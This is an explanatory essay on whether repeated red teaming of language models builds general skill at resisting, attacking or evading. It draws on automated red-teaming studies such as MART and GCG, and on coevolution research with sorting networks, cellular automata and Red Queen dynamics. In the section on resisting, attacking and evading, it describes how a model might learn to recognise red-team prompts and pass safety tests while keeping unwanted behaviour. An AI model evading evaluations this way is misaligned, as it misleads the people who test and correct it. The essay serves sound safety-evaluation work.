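# Does repeated red teaming of a learning model produce general adversarial skill?

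## What the question asks and what would count as an answer

Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find inputs or situations in which it fails. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, use it to find prompts that draw out dangerous, offensive or otherwise unwanted behaviour before outsiders do. The developer usually then trains the model to respond better to the prompts that worked, and the red team tries again. A round consists of attacking the model and then using the results to update the model, the attacker or both. A model may go through many rounds.

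After enough rounds of red teaming, most of the prompts that once worked on a model usually stop working. The model may have learned only how to respond to those particular attacks, in which case a new kind of attack would work as well as it would have before the first round. Or it may have acquired general adversarial skill, meaning skill at resisting, attacking or evading that works against opponents and on tasks absent from training. The difference matters for judging whether a model that withstood its developer's red team will also withstand other attackers.

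Biologists have long asked this question about predators and prey, and computer scientists have asked it for more than three decades about programs that evolve against one another. Both call the process coevolution, in which two or more populations adapt to each other, so each one's standard of success keeps changing. Much of the vocabulary for judging progress in red teaming comes from research on coevolution.

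### One round, step by step

Suppose a developer runs a round of automated red teaming to stop a chatbot from writing phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords.

1. An attacker, here another language model, writes a batch of prompts meant to get a phishing email out of the chatbot. The chatbot, which is the defender, answers each one.
2. A judge decides for each answer whether the defender failed. The judge may be a person, a trained classifier or a simple rule.
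3. The developer updates the defender on good answers to the prompts, or the attacker on the prompts that worked, or both.
4. The attacker writes a new batch against the updated defender, and the next round begins.

The attack success rate is the share of attacks on which the defender fails. Every report of this rate should state how many attempts count as one attack. If an attacker succeeds on 5 percent of single attempts, and the attempts are independent, then 50 attempts at the same goal give a 92 percent chance of at least one success. One study could therefore report 5 percent and another 92 percent for the same pair of models.

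Which side learns in the update matters a great deal. If only the defender learns, and the attacks come from a fixed list, it can succeed by memorising them. An attacker that searches afresh against each new version of the defender provides a harder test, even if its search method never improves. If only the attacker learns, it can keep using the first weakness it finds. If both learn, each success on one side changes the task on the other. Researchers call this co-training when attacker and defender update in the same run, each against the other's recent versions.

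Automated red teaming of chatbots largely goes back to *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), in which only the attacker learned. Until then people had written most test prompts by hand, which left gaps. Microsoft had prepared its chatbot Tay for many kinds of abuse, but still had to withdraw it after users provoked it into sending racist tweets. Perez and colleagues used one language model to write questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters to answer them, and a classifier to flag offensive answers. An attacker with no special training wrote half a million questions, and 18,444 of them (3.7 percent) drew offensive replies. The researchers then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the more offensive the classifier found the reply. In the most aggressive setting, the attacker succeeded more than 40 percent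 of the time, but 78 percent of its questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?" Because the chatbot never changed, the training did little to push the attacker toward other questions. For future work, the researchers proposed training the two models jointly, and expected that repeatedly finding and fixing failures might make the chatbot much more robust.

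A year later, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) ran such a loop for four rounds in *MART*, partly to cut the cost of human red teaming. Meta's Llama 2-Chat had needed more than 350 human red teamers, who produced 14 batches of prompts over several months. In MART, people write only about 2,400 seed prompts, some of which are held out for testing. The attacker and defender both start from the same 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model. In each round, the attacker receives prompts that worked in the previous round and writes similar ones. The defender answers, and two reward models (models trained to imitate human ratings) score every answer, one for safety and one for helpfulness. The attacker is then trained on the prompts that drew low safety scores, and the defender on its own answers that scored high on both counts. *MTSA* (2025), which extends red teaming to conversations of several turns, uses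 MART as a baseline.

### Resisting, attacking and evading

Repeated rounds could build up three different skills, and a broad form of one does not imply a broad form of the others.

Resistance is the defender's ability to behave as intended under attack. A bank clerk who has heard the scam about a grandson stranded abroad will refuse the next caller who tries it. A clerk with general resistance also stops fraudsters with new stories and still serves honest customers who need to wire money today, so a clerk who refuses everyone does not qualify.

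Attack skill is the ability to make a defender fail. A locksmith who has practised on five makes of lock has general attack skill if he can also open a sixth. A developer may want a model with this skill because the model finds weaknesses that people overlook. But Perez and colleagues warned that outsiders could use the same methods to attack commercial models automatically and on a large scale.

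Evasion means passing a test while keeping the behaviour that the test is meant to find or remove. For example, a driver brakes for a speed camera and accelerates after passing it. A driver with general evasion skill can also spot an unmarked police car on an unfamiliar road.

If attack success falls from 30 percent to 5 percent, the defender may have become well behaved (resistance), or it may have become good at recognising the kind of prompt that red teams write (evasion). A red-teaming log is not enough to distinguish the two. The developer hopes that the model learns resistance broadly and does not learn evasion at all. Whether generalisation is desirable therefore depends on the skill, and evidence about one skill is of little use for judging the other skills.

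### The argument for "yes"

The case for expecting broad skill comes from biology. In *The Road to Everywhere*, a doctoral thesis on evolution in nature and in computers, Miconi (2007) traces it from Darwin to the "arms race" that Dawkins and Krebs described in 1979. Darwin noticed that species from large, competitive territories often displace those of small islands. In an arms race, predators get better at hunting as prey get better at escaping, so the average hunt need not succeed more often than it did 50 million years ago, yet a modern predator might slaughter ancient prey. Rosin and Belew applied the idea to computers in the 1990s. They reasoned that every defeat of one side pushes it to create new challenges, which the other side must meet with more general abilities.

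Applied to red teaming, the argument has five premises:

1. The tests change in response to the learner.
2. Changing tests make narrow answers costly.
3. The learner then finds a broad skill, rather than the next narrow answer.
4. It keeps that skill over later rounds.
5. The skill reaches opponents outside training.

All five have to hold, and each can fail on its own.

The tests may stop changing, as when an attacker settles on questions about invisibility and stops asking anything new. The opposite problem arises when one side wins every contest. Miconi and Channon, in *The Strikes-Out Algorithm*, evolved simulated three-dimensional creatures that competed for a box, and in their first version one population regularly pulled far ahead of the other. Once every member of the stronger population could beat every member of the weaker, all the losers had the same record, so selection could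 no longer favor the slightly better ones, and the weaker population drifted at random. The MART loop had a milder form of this problem. When only about 10 percent of new attacks still worked, Ge and colleagues found it hard to collect enough training data for another round. They stopped after the fourth round and suggested bringing in other attack methods or human red teamers.

How much a narrow defence harms the defender depends on how easily the attacker can change its approach. Ge and colleagues also tried an attack called GCG, which adds an optimised and usually ungrammatical string of characters to the end of a harmful request. In the first round, GCG drew out more harmful answers than any other method they compared. It became much less effective after one round of training the defender, which the researchers thought was probably because such strings are easy to recognise. The defender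 that trained on these attacks improved only modestly on requests in ordinary language. Its defence was narrow, but an attacker limited to GCG could not exploit that.

The argument depends mostly on the premise about finding a broad skill. In any single round, a narrow patch and a broad skill that stop the same attacks get the same reward, so training can't favor the broad skill for its usefulness in later rounds. The hope is that the list of patches grows with every round until a general rule becomes easier to learn than the list. That may well happen when the attacks are varied and the learner can represent the rule, but it may also not happen for a very long time. Miconi points out that coevolution keeps populations moving, but that they can stay within a small region of the possible strategies.

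A separate problem is that the defender can forget old defences. If the current attacker has stopped using an earlier trick, the current round of training doesn't penalise the defender for forgetting how to counter it. The obvious remedy is to train against old attackers too, but this doesn't settle whether the defender's skill extends to new ones, because the old attackers may all have been of one kind.

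### Better against whom?

Retention and reach both raise the question of what it means for a learner to get "better". Miconi argues that the word has no meaning until someone names a set of opponents and a way of combining results against them. For example, suppose player A beats everyone except Z, and Z beats nobody except A. Z is the better player in a direct match, but hardly anyone who wanted a strong player would choose Z.

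Let s(A, D) be the attack success rate of attacker A against defender D, and let F(D, S) be the average of s(A, D) over all attackers A in a set S. A new defender is better than an old one, relative to S, if it has a lower F(D, S). Miconi's three kinds of progress differ only in the choice of S.

- Local progress: S contains the current attackers.
- Historical progress: S contains all attackers met so far in the run.
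- Global progress: S contains every possible attacker, including those that the defender has never met.

The average is one of several ways to compare defenders. Under a stricter rule, Pareto dominance, the new defender is better only if it does at least as well against every attacker in S and better against at least one. This rule often can't rank two defenders, since most changes help against some attackers and hurt against others. Someone who fears a single disastrous failure might look instead at the worst result in S, because an average attack success rate of 5 percent can include one attacker that succeeds nine times out of ten.

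Natural selection acts only on local progress, because an animal's survival depends on the opponents it faces now. The same is true of training a model on the current round's attacks. According to Miconi, early work on coevolution nonetheless assumed, often implicitly, that local progress adds up to historical progress and that historical progress amounts to global progress. Neither assumption holds in general. A developer who concludes that a model is now robust because attack success fell from one round to the next makes both assumptions.

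### Two runs with the same log

A round-by-round log does not reliably show even local progress. Cliff and Miller met this problem in the 1990s, when they evolved simulated pursuers and evaders. Researchers usually track an evolving population by plotting its score over time. But Cliff and Miller scored each generation against that generation's opponents, which were also changing, so the points on the curve had no common scale. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, call such curves "effectively meaningless" because an observer cannot tell from them whether the two sides are progressing, cycling or drifting at random. Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, explain that a flat stretch may mean that neither side is improving or that both are, and that a rise on one side may come from a decline on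 the other.

In an invented example, two developers each train an attacker and a defender against one another and save a copy of both in each of three rounds. This gives each developer attackers A1, A2 and A3 and defenders D1, D2 and D3. They then run every attacker against every defender. The entries give attack success in percent.

In the first run, both sides improve:

| | D1 | D2 | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|
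| A1 | 30 | 10 | 5 |
| A2 | 55 | 30 | 10 |
| A3 | 75 | 55 | 30 |

In the second run, both sides go in a circle:

| | D1 | D2 | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 30 | 5 | 70 |
| A2 | 70 | 30 | 5 |
| A3 | 5 | 70 | 30 |

During training, each attacker faced only the defender from its own round, so both logs contain only the diagonal, which is 30, 30, 30 in each.

Off the diagonal, the tables are very different. In the first run, the average failure rate over all three attackers falls from 53 percent for D1 to 32 for D2 and 15 for D3. The attackers improve just as much, which is why the diagonal stays flat. In the second run, every defender and every attacker averages 35 percent. D2 learned to stop A1 and D3 learned to stop A2, but D3 lost D2's ability to stop A1. It fails on 70 percent of A1's attacks, more than twice as often as D1 did, so an attacker that returned to its first method would usually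 succeed.

Recording the score after each defender update as well, before the attacker learns anything new, would not show the developers which run is going in a circle. The scores would be 30, 10, 30, 10, 30 in the first run and 30, 5, 30, 5, 30 in the second. Every defender update in both runs makes progress against the current attacker, and the second run, which goes in a circle, looks slightly better. The difference appears when the developers bring back old attackers. Against A1 and A2 together, the first run's defender improves from an average of 20 percent at D2 to 7.5 percent at D3, while the second run's defender worsens from 17.5 percent to 37.5 percent.

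The MART results show the same problem in a real run. They give the share of the defender's answers that the safety reward model scored as unsafe, in percent, on each round's new attacks and on two fixed sets of prompts that people had written:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New attacks of that round | 29.7 | 31.9 | 20.3 | 10.2 |
| SafeEval (held-out prompts from the seed collection) | 15.4 | 10.1 | 5.9 | 4.8 |
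| Anthropic Harmless (prompts from another developer) | 15.1 | 10.0 | 7.3 | 6.9 |

Between the first and second rounds, the failure rate rose slightly on new attacks but fell by about a third on both fixed sets. The defender had improved, and the attacker most likely had too. A developer who saw only the row for new attacks might have concluded that training had achieved nothing. In the last two rounds, the failure rate fell in every row. The result on new attacks is again ambiguous, because the defender may have improved more than the attacker, or the attacker may have been finding fewer new kinds of attack. Running the fourth-round attacker against the first-round defender would help distinguish these explanations.

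The results on the fixed sets are good evidence that some of what the defender learned carried over to prompts absent from its training, suggesting that it did more than memorise answers. The evidence is limited because the SafeEval prompts share their topics and styles with the attacker's starting seeds, and nobody adapted either set to the trained defender. On the less familiar set, the defender improved less and had nearly stopped improving by the fourth round.

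Cliff and Miller's remedy was to fill in part of the table. They put the best individual of each generation against the best opponents of all earlier generations and shaded each cell by the result. Steady progress makes the picture darken or lighten smoothly, and regular cycling produces diagonal bands. Cartlidge and Bullock counted 22 such pictures in the literature. Eight showed progress, four showed no progress, and ten showed an irregular patchwork like a tartan. None showed regular bands. Cartlidge and Bullock also showed, using simple rock-paper-scissors players, that both irregular cycling and random drift can produce a tartan. The filled-in table therefore prevents some mistakes that are easy to make from the log, but it doesn't always show what caused a pattern.

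It also has an inherent limit, because all its attackers and defenders come from one run. Miconi and Channon, in *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, caution that it would be "quite wrong" to infer general superiority from such a record, and they compare creatures from separate runs instead. In the example above, suppose that an attacker B from another run succeeds on 60 percent of attempts against each of D1, D2 and D3. The first table would still be correct, and D3 would still have made clear historical progress, but it would be no better than D1 or D2 at resisting B.

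### What a good test needs

Some requirements apply regardless of the opponents. The judge should be independent of the training, because a learner can come to satisfy the judge that selected its training data. MART cut unsafe answers on SafeEval by 84.7 percent compared with the same model without safety training, as measured by the reward model that also guided training, but by 53.7 percent according to human raters. The tester should also check ordinary requests, since a defender that refuses everything would score perfectly on safety. Ge and colleagues did this and found that helpfulness fell by 3 to 4 percent between the first and fourth rounds on their own test and barely changed on a public one. Finally, because the question is about repetition, the fair comparison is with a defender trained on equally many attacks collected all at once. Without that comparison, an improvement may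 be due entirely to the amount of training.

The next part of the test pits the model against earlier versions of the attacker. This shows whether the model has forgotten how to handle old attacks or is cycling through the same strategies. The test takes little extra work because these attackers already exist, but the developer has to save copies of them throughout training.

New opponents have to come from outside the training run. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025), a comparison of training methods on simulated predator and prey robots, estimates global progress with opponents from independent runs because the learner has never met them. For language models, the pool can also include attackers trained against a different defender, attack methods left out of training, and people. No sample covers every possible attacker, so the result is always an estimate. It is more informative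 if the new attackers differ in kind from those used in training, since many attackers that behave alike test little more than one does.

The last requirement is an attacker that is free to adapt. Both old and new opponents may bring attacks they developed against other defenders, and a defender can block all of those with a defense that is easy to get around once an attacker tries. Perez and colleagues point out that the defender has to withstand every possible attack, while the attacker needs only one that works. The tester therefore freezes the defender, trains a fresh attacker against it, and reports how attack success grows with the number of attempts and the computing power used. If success returns to its old level within a few hundred attempts, the defender had learned to stop only certain attackers. If it stays low while the budget grows a hundredfold, the case for general resistance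 is much stronger. To test attack skill, the tester reverses the roles. The attacker faces saved defenders, then defenders from other runs, and then a defender whose developer may study the attacks and patch against them, which will soon stop an attacker that relies on a single method.

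## Sorting networks and test cases that evolve against them

Sorting networks are simple circuits that put numbers in order. Testers can check them completely, whereas they can only estimate a chatbot's general resistance. In *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, Hillis (1990) evolved sorting networks against test cases that evolved to make the networks fail.

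### Sorting with a fixed list of comparisons

In a sorting network, values travel along parallel wires. A comparator connects two wires and puts the smaller value on the upper one and the larger on the lower one. The designer fixes the list of comparators in advance, so it doesn't depend on the values. This suits hardware, and *Depth-13 Sorting Networks for 28 Channels* (Wang, 2025) mentions graphics processors and cryptographic protocols among the uses. Every comparator takes time or circuitry, so designers look for networks with as few as possible.

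Sorting four values requires five comparators. *Optimal-Depth Sorting Networks* (2014) gives the example network (1,2), (3,4), (1,3), (2,4), (2,3). Here (1,2) means a comparator between wires 1 and 2, counted from the top. The table shows how two inputs move through this network.

| Comparator | Four numbers | 0s and 1s |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 1 4 2 | 1 0 1 0 |
| (1,2) | 1 3 4 2 | 0 1 1 0 |
| (3,4) | 1 3 2 4 | 0 1 0 1 |
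| (1,3) | 1 3 2 4 | 0 1 0 1 |
| (2,4) | 1 3 2 4 | 0 1 0 1 |
| (2,3) | 1 2 3 4 | 0 0 1 1 |

The first four comparators always bring the smallest value to the top and the largest to the bottom. The last one puts the middle two in order.

Checking a network on every ordering of its inputs takes 24 tests for four wires and about 21 trillion for 16. By the zero-one principle, though, a network that sorts every string of 0s and 1s sorts any input. For example, a four-wire network missing its last comparator can turn 3 1 4 2 into 1 3 2 4, with 3 ahead of 2. Replacing every number from 3 upward with 1 and every smaller number with 0 turns the input into 1 0 1 0 and the output into 0 1 0 1, which is also out of order. The network would give the same output if it started with 1 0 1 0, because a comparator only puts two values in order, so it makes no difference whether the replacement happens before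 or after the network runs. In the same way, any failure on numbers implies a failure on some string of 0s and 1s. Four wires therefore need only 2⁴ = 16 tests, and 16 wires need 2¹⁶ = 65,536, which a computer can run almost instantly.

Without its last comparator, the four-wire network fails on 4 of the 16 binary inputs: 0101, 0110, 1001 and 1010. A random test misses the flaw 75 percent of the time, and ten random tests all miss it about 5.6 percent of the time (0.75¹⁰), while a test that has evolved into 1010 always exposes the flaw.

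Larger networks can fail on a much smaller share of inputs. If a 16-wire network fails on a single binary input, a batch of ten random tests has about one chance in 6,500 of including that input. According to Wolfram Science, a network needs far fewer comparators if it is allowed to get even one binary case wrong. A search that favours short networks and tests them on small random samples will therefore tend to produce networks that are almost right.

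### Hillis's networks and their parasites

Hillis chose 16 wires because the problem had a history of surprises. In 1962 Bose and Nelson published a method that needed 65 comparators for 16 wires, and they conjectured that this was the minimum. Two years later Batcher, and independently Floyd and Knuth, found a network with 63, which many people again took to be the best possible. In 1969 Shapiro found a network with 62, and later that year Green found one with 60. Each comparator can connect any of 120 pairs of wires, so there are more than 10¹²⁴ sequences of 60 comparators, too many to check one by one.

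Hillis modelled his encoding on animals that carry two copies of each chromosome. An individual had 15 pairs of chromosomes, and each chromosome listed four comparators as eight four-bit numbers, one for each wire a comparator connected. This gave 60 positions with two entries each. Where the two entries matched, the network got one comparator, and where they differed it got both, so its length could range from 60 to 120. Hillis wanted to allow long networks during the search because it may be easier to shorten a working network than to fix a short one with a bug. He set the minimum at 60 so that the search could match the length of Green's network.

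The population consisted of 65,536 individuals on a two-dimensional grid with its opposite edges joined. Each network's score was the share of a random sample of test cases that it sorted correctly. The better-scoring half then mated with others nearby, and about one chromosome site in a thousand mutated. Hillis ran this for up to 5,000 generations. Typically, one good solution or a few equally good ones appeared early and spread until each dominated an area of the grid. Crosses between neighbouring areas produced networks that didn't work, and the population usually stopped improving. The best network had 65 comparators, as many as Bose and Nelson's.

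Hillis examined the runs and found two problems. Once the population had a reasonable solution, most ways of improving that solution would have made it worse first. And after a few generations, almost all networks passed almost all the tests, so the scores hardly distinguished a good network from a slightly better one.

He therefore added a second population, which he called parasites, to the same grid. Each parasite was a set of 10 to 20 test cases for the network at its location. The network was scored on how many of these cases it sorted correctly, and the parasite on how many the network got wrong. The parasites mutated, mated and died out by the same procedure as the networks. With parasites, the best network had 61 comparators, fewer than Shapiro's and one more than Green's.

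Hillis gives two reasons for the improvement. One is that parasites come to target flaws that many networks share. Suppose that most four-wire networks in one part of a grid lack the comparator (2,3). A parasite carrying the test case 1010 scores there and has more offspring than one carrying 0011, so 1010 spreads. The few networks that have the comparator now do better than their neighbours, and the population moves away from a solution it would otherwise have settled on. When most networks have the comparator, 1010 no longer scores, and tests for other flaws replace it. Hillis describes this cycle as "successive waves of epidemic and immunity". His runs with fixed scoring tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, while runs with parasites were still changing after tens of thousands.

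The other reason is that parasites reduce the amount of testing needed. Most cases in a random sample are ones that every network already passes, while evolving parasites consist mostly of cases that some networks still fail, so a handful per network is enough. The parasite population also preserves useful tests. A grid with 65,536 parasites of ten cases each holds about 655,000 test cases at a time, and a case that exposes a rare flaw can multiply, whereas random sampling would discard it in the next generation.

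### How much the parasites contributed

Most of the shortest known 16-wire networks begin with the same 32 comparators, and Hillis started every network in the population with them. If evolution kept them unchanged, it had to fill only 28 of the 60 positions, which cuts the number of possible sequences from over 10¹²⁴ to about 10⁵⁸. Both versions of the experiment seem to have had this head start, so it probably doesn't explain the gap between 65 and 61 comparators, but it makes both results less impressive as discoveries.

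The gap is harder to judge, because Hillis reports only the best network from each version. He writes that the runs with parasites were consistently better and faster, but he gives neither the number of runs nor their average results. If he ran the version with parasites more often, it had more chances to produce an unusually good network. The runs with parasites also lasted many more generations, but this matters less because the runs without them had stopped improving and a generation with parasites took less computing.

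Hillis's paper has another gap, which matters more for red teaming. He also tried varying the test cases over time and across the grid without letting them evolve, but he describes only the evolving tests in detail because they gave the most interesting results. The paper therefore leaves open how much of the benefit came from tests aimed at the networks' flaws, and how much would have come from any tests that kept changing.

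Later searches reached 60 comparators without parasites. *Evolving Minimal-Size Sorting Networks* (Valsalam and Miikkulainen, 2011) describes an evolutionary method that did so by building up symmetrical networks step by step. The SorterHunter program also found a 60-comparator network, and Dobbelaere's *Smallest and fastest sorting networks for a given number of inputs* notes that its last three layers are identical to those of Green's network. For this problem, a good representation of the solutions made up for the lack of an adversary.

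The record for 16 wires in Dobbelaere's table, last updated in April 2025, is still 60 comparators. The proven lower bound is 57, so Hillis's network has at most four more comparators than the minimum. Jannis Harder proved the minimum size for 11 and 12 wires in *An Answer to the Bose–Nelson Sorting Problem for 11 and 12 Channels* (2020). As of August 2026, *Optimal sorting networks*, an entry in an online list of open problems, gave 12 wires as the largest case with a proven minimum. Ganesan's *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes an AI research agent that worked on the 31-wire case in October 2026 and tied the record of 180 comparators.

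### A controlled comparison

In *A comparison of evolutionary and coevolutionary search*, Pagie and Mitchell supply much of what Hillis left out. They ran 100 simulations with evolving tests and 100 with random ones, then another 100 to find out which property of the evolving tests mattered.

Pagie and Mitchell used a different task, set on a ring of 149 cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, all cells update at once by the same rule, which gives a cell's new value from its present value and those of its three neighbours on each side. After 320 steps, the whole ring should hold 1s if it started with a majority of 1s, and 0s if it started with a majority of 0s. This is hard because the correct answer depends on all 149 cells, but each cell responds to only seven at each step. No rule of this type is right for every string of every length. There are 2¹⁴⁹ possible starting strings,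 too many for the complete check that is possible with sorting networks, so Pagie and Mitchell estimated each rule's accuracy on random strings. Most of these have nearly equal numbers of 0s and 1s, which makes them the hardest to classify.

Evolution usually finds three kinds of strategy, in this order:

- A default strategy gives the same answer for every string, and so is right about half the time.
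- A block-expanding strategy gives one answer, say 0, unless the string contains a long enough block of 1s, typically seven or more. The block then grows until it fills the ring. Accuracy is between 0.55 and 0.72.
- A particle strategy produces patterns that interact across the ring, which lets it combine evidence from distant cells. Accuracy is 0.72 or higher.

Pagie and Mitchell counted only particle strategies as high quality. They placed 900 rules on a 30 by 30 grid, with one starting string at each site as a test. In each generation, every rule classified nine strings, its own and those of the eight sites around it. They compared versions of this setup that differed only in where the strings came from. Each run lasted 5,000 generations and used about 40 million classifications, so no version got more testing than another.

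| Source of the test strings | Runs that found a particle strategy, out of 100 | Average accuracy of the best particle strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Strings evolve bit by bit | 86 | 0.76 |
| Only the proportion of 1s evolves | 23 | 0.80 |
| New random strings every generation | 2 | not reported |

The difference between 86 and 2 is much too large to be due to chance. Every run in all three versions found block-expanding strategies, but with random strings almost none improved on them. The random strings covered all proportions of 1s equally, so most had a clear majority, and a block-expanding rule classifies those well enough to score highly. As in Hillis's runs without parasites, most tests were too easy to reward an improvement.

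Evolving strings put block-expanding rules under much more pressure. A string of mostly 0s can contain a block of 1s just long enough to trigger the expansion, which makes the rule give the wrong answer. Pagie and Mitchell call this a deceptive block. They counted blocks of at least seven identical cells that would appear in fewer than 1 percent of random strings with the same proportion of 1s. In the run they examined, such blocks were far more common than expected by chance while block-expanding rules were the best in the population. A rule could then do better only by weighing evidence from more of the ring, as particle strategies do.

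To check this explanation, Pagie and Mitchell ran the version in which only the proportion of 1s could evolve. The computer drew a new random string for every proportion in each generation, so a successful deceptive block could not be passed on. Successful runs dropped from 86 to 23. Most of the advantage over random tests therefore depended on strings whose specific patterns exploited the current rules.

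Yet 23 is far more than 2, so adapting the difficulty helped even without such patterns. The early strings were fairly easy, but as the rules improved, the strings moved closer to an even split, with peaks at about 48 and 55 percent 1s by the end of a typical run. The tests therefore stayed hard enough to favour better rules without being too hard for the early ones.

The scoring of the evolving strings probably helped too. Hillis's parasites received the same score for every failure, but Pagie and Mitchell gave a string more credit for causing an error if its majority was clear. This scoring discouraged strings from evolving toward near-ties that hardly any rule could classify. Without such measures, earlier experiments on this task often ended with both populations oscillating between opposite strategies.

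Pagie and Mitchell also observed the diversity that Hillis had hoped for. When the strings evolved, default and block-expanding rules survived alongside better ones, whereas with random strings each improvement took over the whole grid. They could not tell whether the diversity helped the search or was a by-product.

### Why the more successful tests produced less general rules

Evolving whole strings produced good strategies nearly four times as often as evolving only the proportion of 1s, but its best particle strategies were somewhat worse, averaging 0.76 compared with 0.80.

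Pagie and Mitchell suggest that the cause is the same targeting that made the search succeed. A string that has evolved to defeat the current rules is unlike most strings, and a rule survives by handling the strings around it. If one rule does better on an odd pattern now common on the grid and another does better on ordinary near-even strings, the first will have more offspring even if the second is more accurate overall. When the computer redraws the strings every generation, no odd pattern lasts long enough for rules to adapt to it, and the rules are tested on a more representative sample.

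Measurements from one run fit this account. In each generation, Pagie and Mitchell compared the rules' accuracy on the evolved strings with their accuracy on random strings that had the same proportions of 1s. Once block-expanding rules had appeared, accuracy was lower on the evolved strings for the rest of the run. Evolution kept producing strings with patterns that misled the rules, including those that used particle strategies. Five fairly accurate particle rules from the last generation did better on strings from the block-expanding period than on matching random ones, so the blocks that had misled earlier rules no longer lowered their accuracy. Strings from the later particle period still did, so these rules had other weaknesses.

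The explanation is plausible but unproven. The two averages cover only runs that found a particle strategy, 86 in one version and 23 in the other, and the 23 may have been unusual in a way that also made their rules more accurate. Pagie and Mitchell did not try switching from evolved to random patterns once a particle strategy had appeared. Switching might have combined the advantages of both.

The better kind of test depends on how many runs are possible. For a single run, it is better to let whole strings evolve, because a run in which only the proportion evolves will probably stop at a block-expanding rule. But someone who can do ten runs and keep the best rule has a 93 percent chance of at least one success when only the proportion evolves, and can expect a more accurate rule. Developers who red team a language model face a similar choice. Attacks built around the model's current flaws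 are good at forcing it out of a bad strategy, but if they make up most of its training, the model may adapt to their peculiarities and do worse on the inputs it will usually meet.

### Skill at sorting

A correct sorting network handles every possible test, including those that no parasite ever contained, so it has achieved global progress on this one task, but it did so by sorting well. Green's network was developed without parasites, and no parasite could make it fail. Neither his network nor Hillis's can detect an attack or change in response to one, and neither would help with a different task.

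Sorting networks also had little room to memorize answers to particular tests. In Hillis's encoding, a list of 60 comparators takes 480 bits, too few to store separate answers to 65,536 tests, and each comparator acts on every input that passes through. A repair for one failing string therefore usually changes what happens to many others, and a short network can pass all the tests only if its comparators work together as a general method. A language model with billions of parameters has far more room to learn a separate response to each attack. Red teaming a language model also lacks the perfect test of success that Hillis had, which was whether the numbers came out in order.

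The parasites acquired even less that would carry over. In the four-wire example, a parasite made up of 0101, 0110, 1001 and 1010 always defeats a network that lacks the comparator (2,3). If the missing comparator is (1,3) instead, the network fails on 1100, 1101 and 1110 but sorts all four of the parasite's strings correctly. The parasite is only a list of strings, so it can't examine the new network for weaknesses. Mutation and selection across the whole population found new flaws, and that procedure was no better at finding them in the last generation than in the first.

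## Red Queen dynamics and cycling

Hillis's sorting networks had a fixed goal. Once a network sorts every string, no new parasite can make it fail. Attackers and defenders usually have no such goal. A defence that works against current attacks may be useless against later ones, or even a hindrance, so both sides can keep adapting without getting better overall.

### The Red Queen hypothesis

In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen reported that, within a group of related organisms in the fossil record, old lineages died out at about the same rate as young ones, although the old ones had had far longer to adapt. He suggested that much of a species' environment consists of other species, which also adapt, so an improvement in one makes conditions worse for the rest, and each has to keep evolving to hold its position. Van Valen named the hypothesis after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*,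 who tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can just to stay where she is.

Broadly defined, Red Queen dynamics are continual adaptation by two opposing sides that may leave neither better off relative to the other. Both sides may be improving, as in an arms race, or each may be swapping one trick for another, which biologists call fluctuating selection. Some biologists use the term "Red Queen" only for fluctuating selection.

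Dawkins and Krebs listed four possible outcomes of an arms race other than endless escalation. One lineage may drive the other to extinction. One may reach its optimum and so prevent the other from reaching its own. Both may settle at a shared local optimum, as flowers and bees seem to have done. Or the race may cycle without reaching a stable end. An optimum here is the best compromise between defence and everything else an animal needs, so a side that reaches it may still lose to some opponents.

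### Two models of infection

Whether adaptations accumulate depends on how much each one protects against. Biologists who study infection use two simple models that differ on this point. In the tables below, 1 means the virus infects the host and 0 means it does not.

In the gene-for-gene model, hosts can add one resistance gene to another, and viruses can add ways around them. A virus infects every host whose level of resistance is no higher than its own level:

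| | Virus 0 | Virus 1 | Virus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Host 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Host 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the matching-allele model, each virus infects only the type of host that it fits, as a key fits one lock:

| | Virus A | Virus B | Virus C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Host B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Host C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If all three viruses are equally common, the viruses in the first table infect Host 0 every time, Host 1 two times in three and Host 2 one time in three. Hosts there can evolve resistance to more viruses. In the second table, every host is infected equally often, and a host that gains resistance to one virus loses resistance to another. *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?* accordingly links gene-for-gene infection to arms races, in which better types replace worse ones, and matching alleles to selection that favours whichever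 type is rare.

It is easiest to see why rare types do well when each side has only two types. In *Eco-evolutionary cycles in a matching type predator-prey interaction*, Costa, Czuppon and Forien (2026) analysed a model in which type 0 predators hunt only type 0 prey and type 1 predators hunt only type 1 prey. While most predators are type 0, type 1 prey survive better and take over. Type 1 predators then find more food and take over in turn, which gives type 0 prey the advantage again. Costa and colleagues also found that the cycling eventually stops if members of the same species compete with each other. It may end in a steady mix of all four types, but each type of prey then still has a predator that hunts it, so the prey are no better defended than when the cycling began.

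The gene-for-gene model can also cycle if greater breadth means fewer offspring. Suppose a host has 10 offspring but loses 6 if a virus infects it and 1 for each level of resistance. Against an even mix of viruses, Hosts 0, 1 and 2 average 4, 5 and 6 offspring, so broad resistance spreads. Virus 2 then has the advantage because it infects every host. Once it is the only virus left, the hosts have 4, 3 and 2 offspring, and the unprotected ones take over. If breadth also reduces the viruses' reproduction, Virus 0 then outcompetes Virus 2, and resistance becomes an advantage again. If each level of resistance reduced offspring by 3 instead of 1, broad resistance would not be an advantage even against the even mix.

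Red teaming may resemble either model. A chatbot that recognises what a request is for, however the user words it, can gain new protection while keeping the old. If it instead learns to refuse one particular phrasing, it has a key-and-lock defence, which works only against that phrasing. Broader defences usually make a chatbot less helpful, because it also refuses some legitimate requests. Developers train for helpfulness too, which pushes the chatbot to drop any defence that current attacks do not trigger.

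### Bacteria and the viruses that infect them

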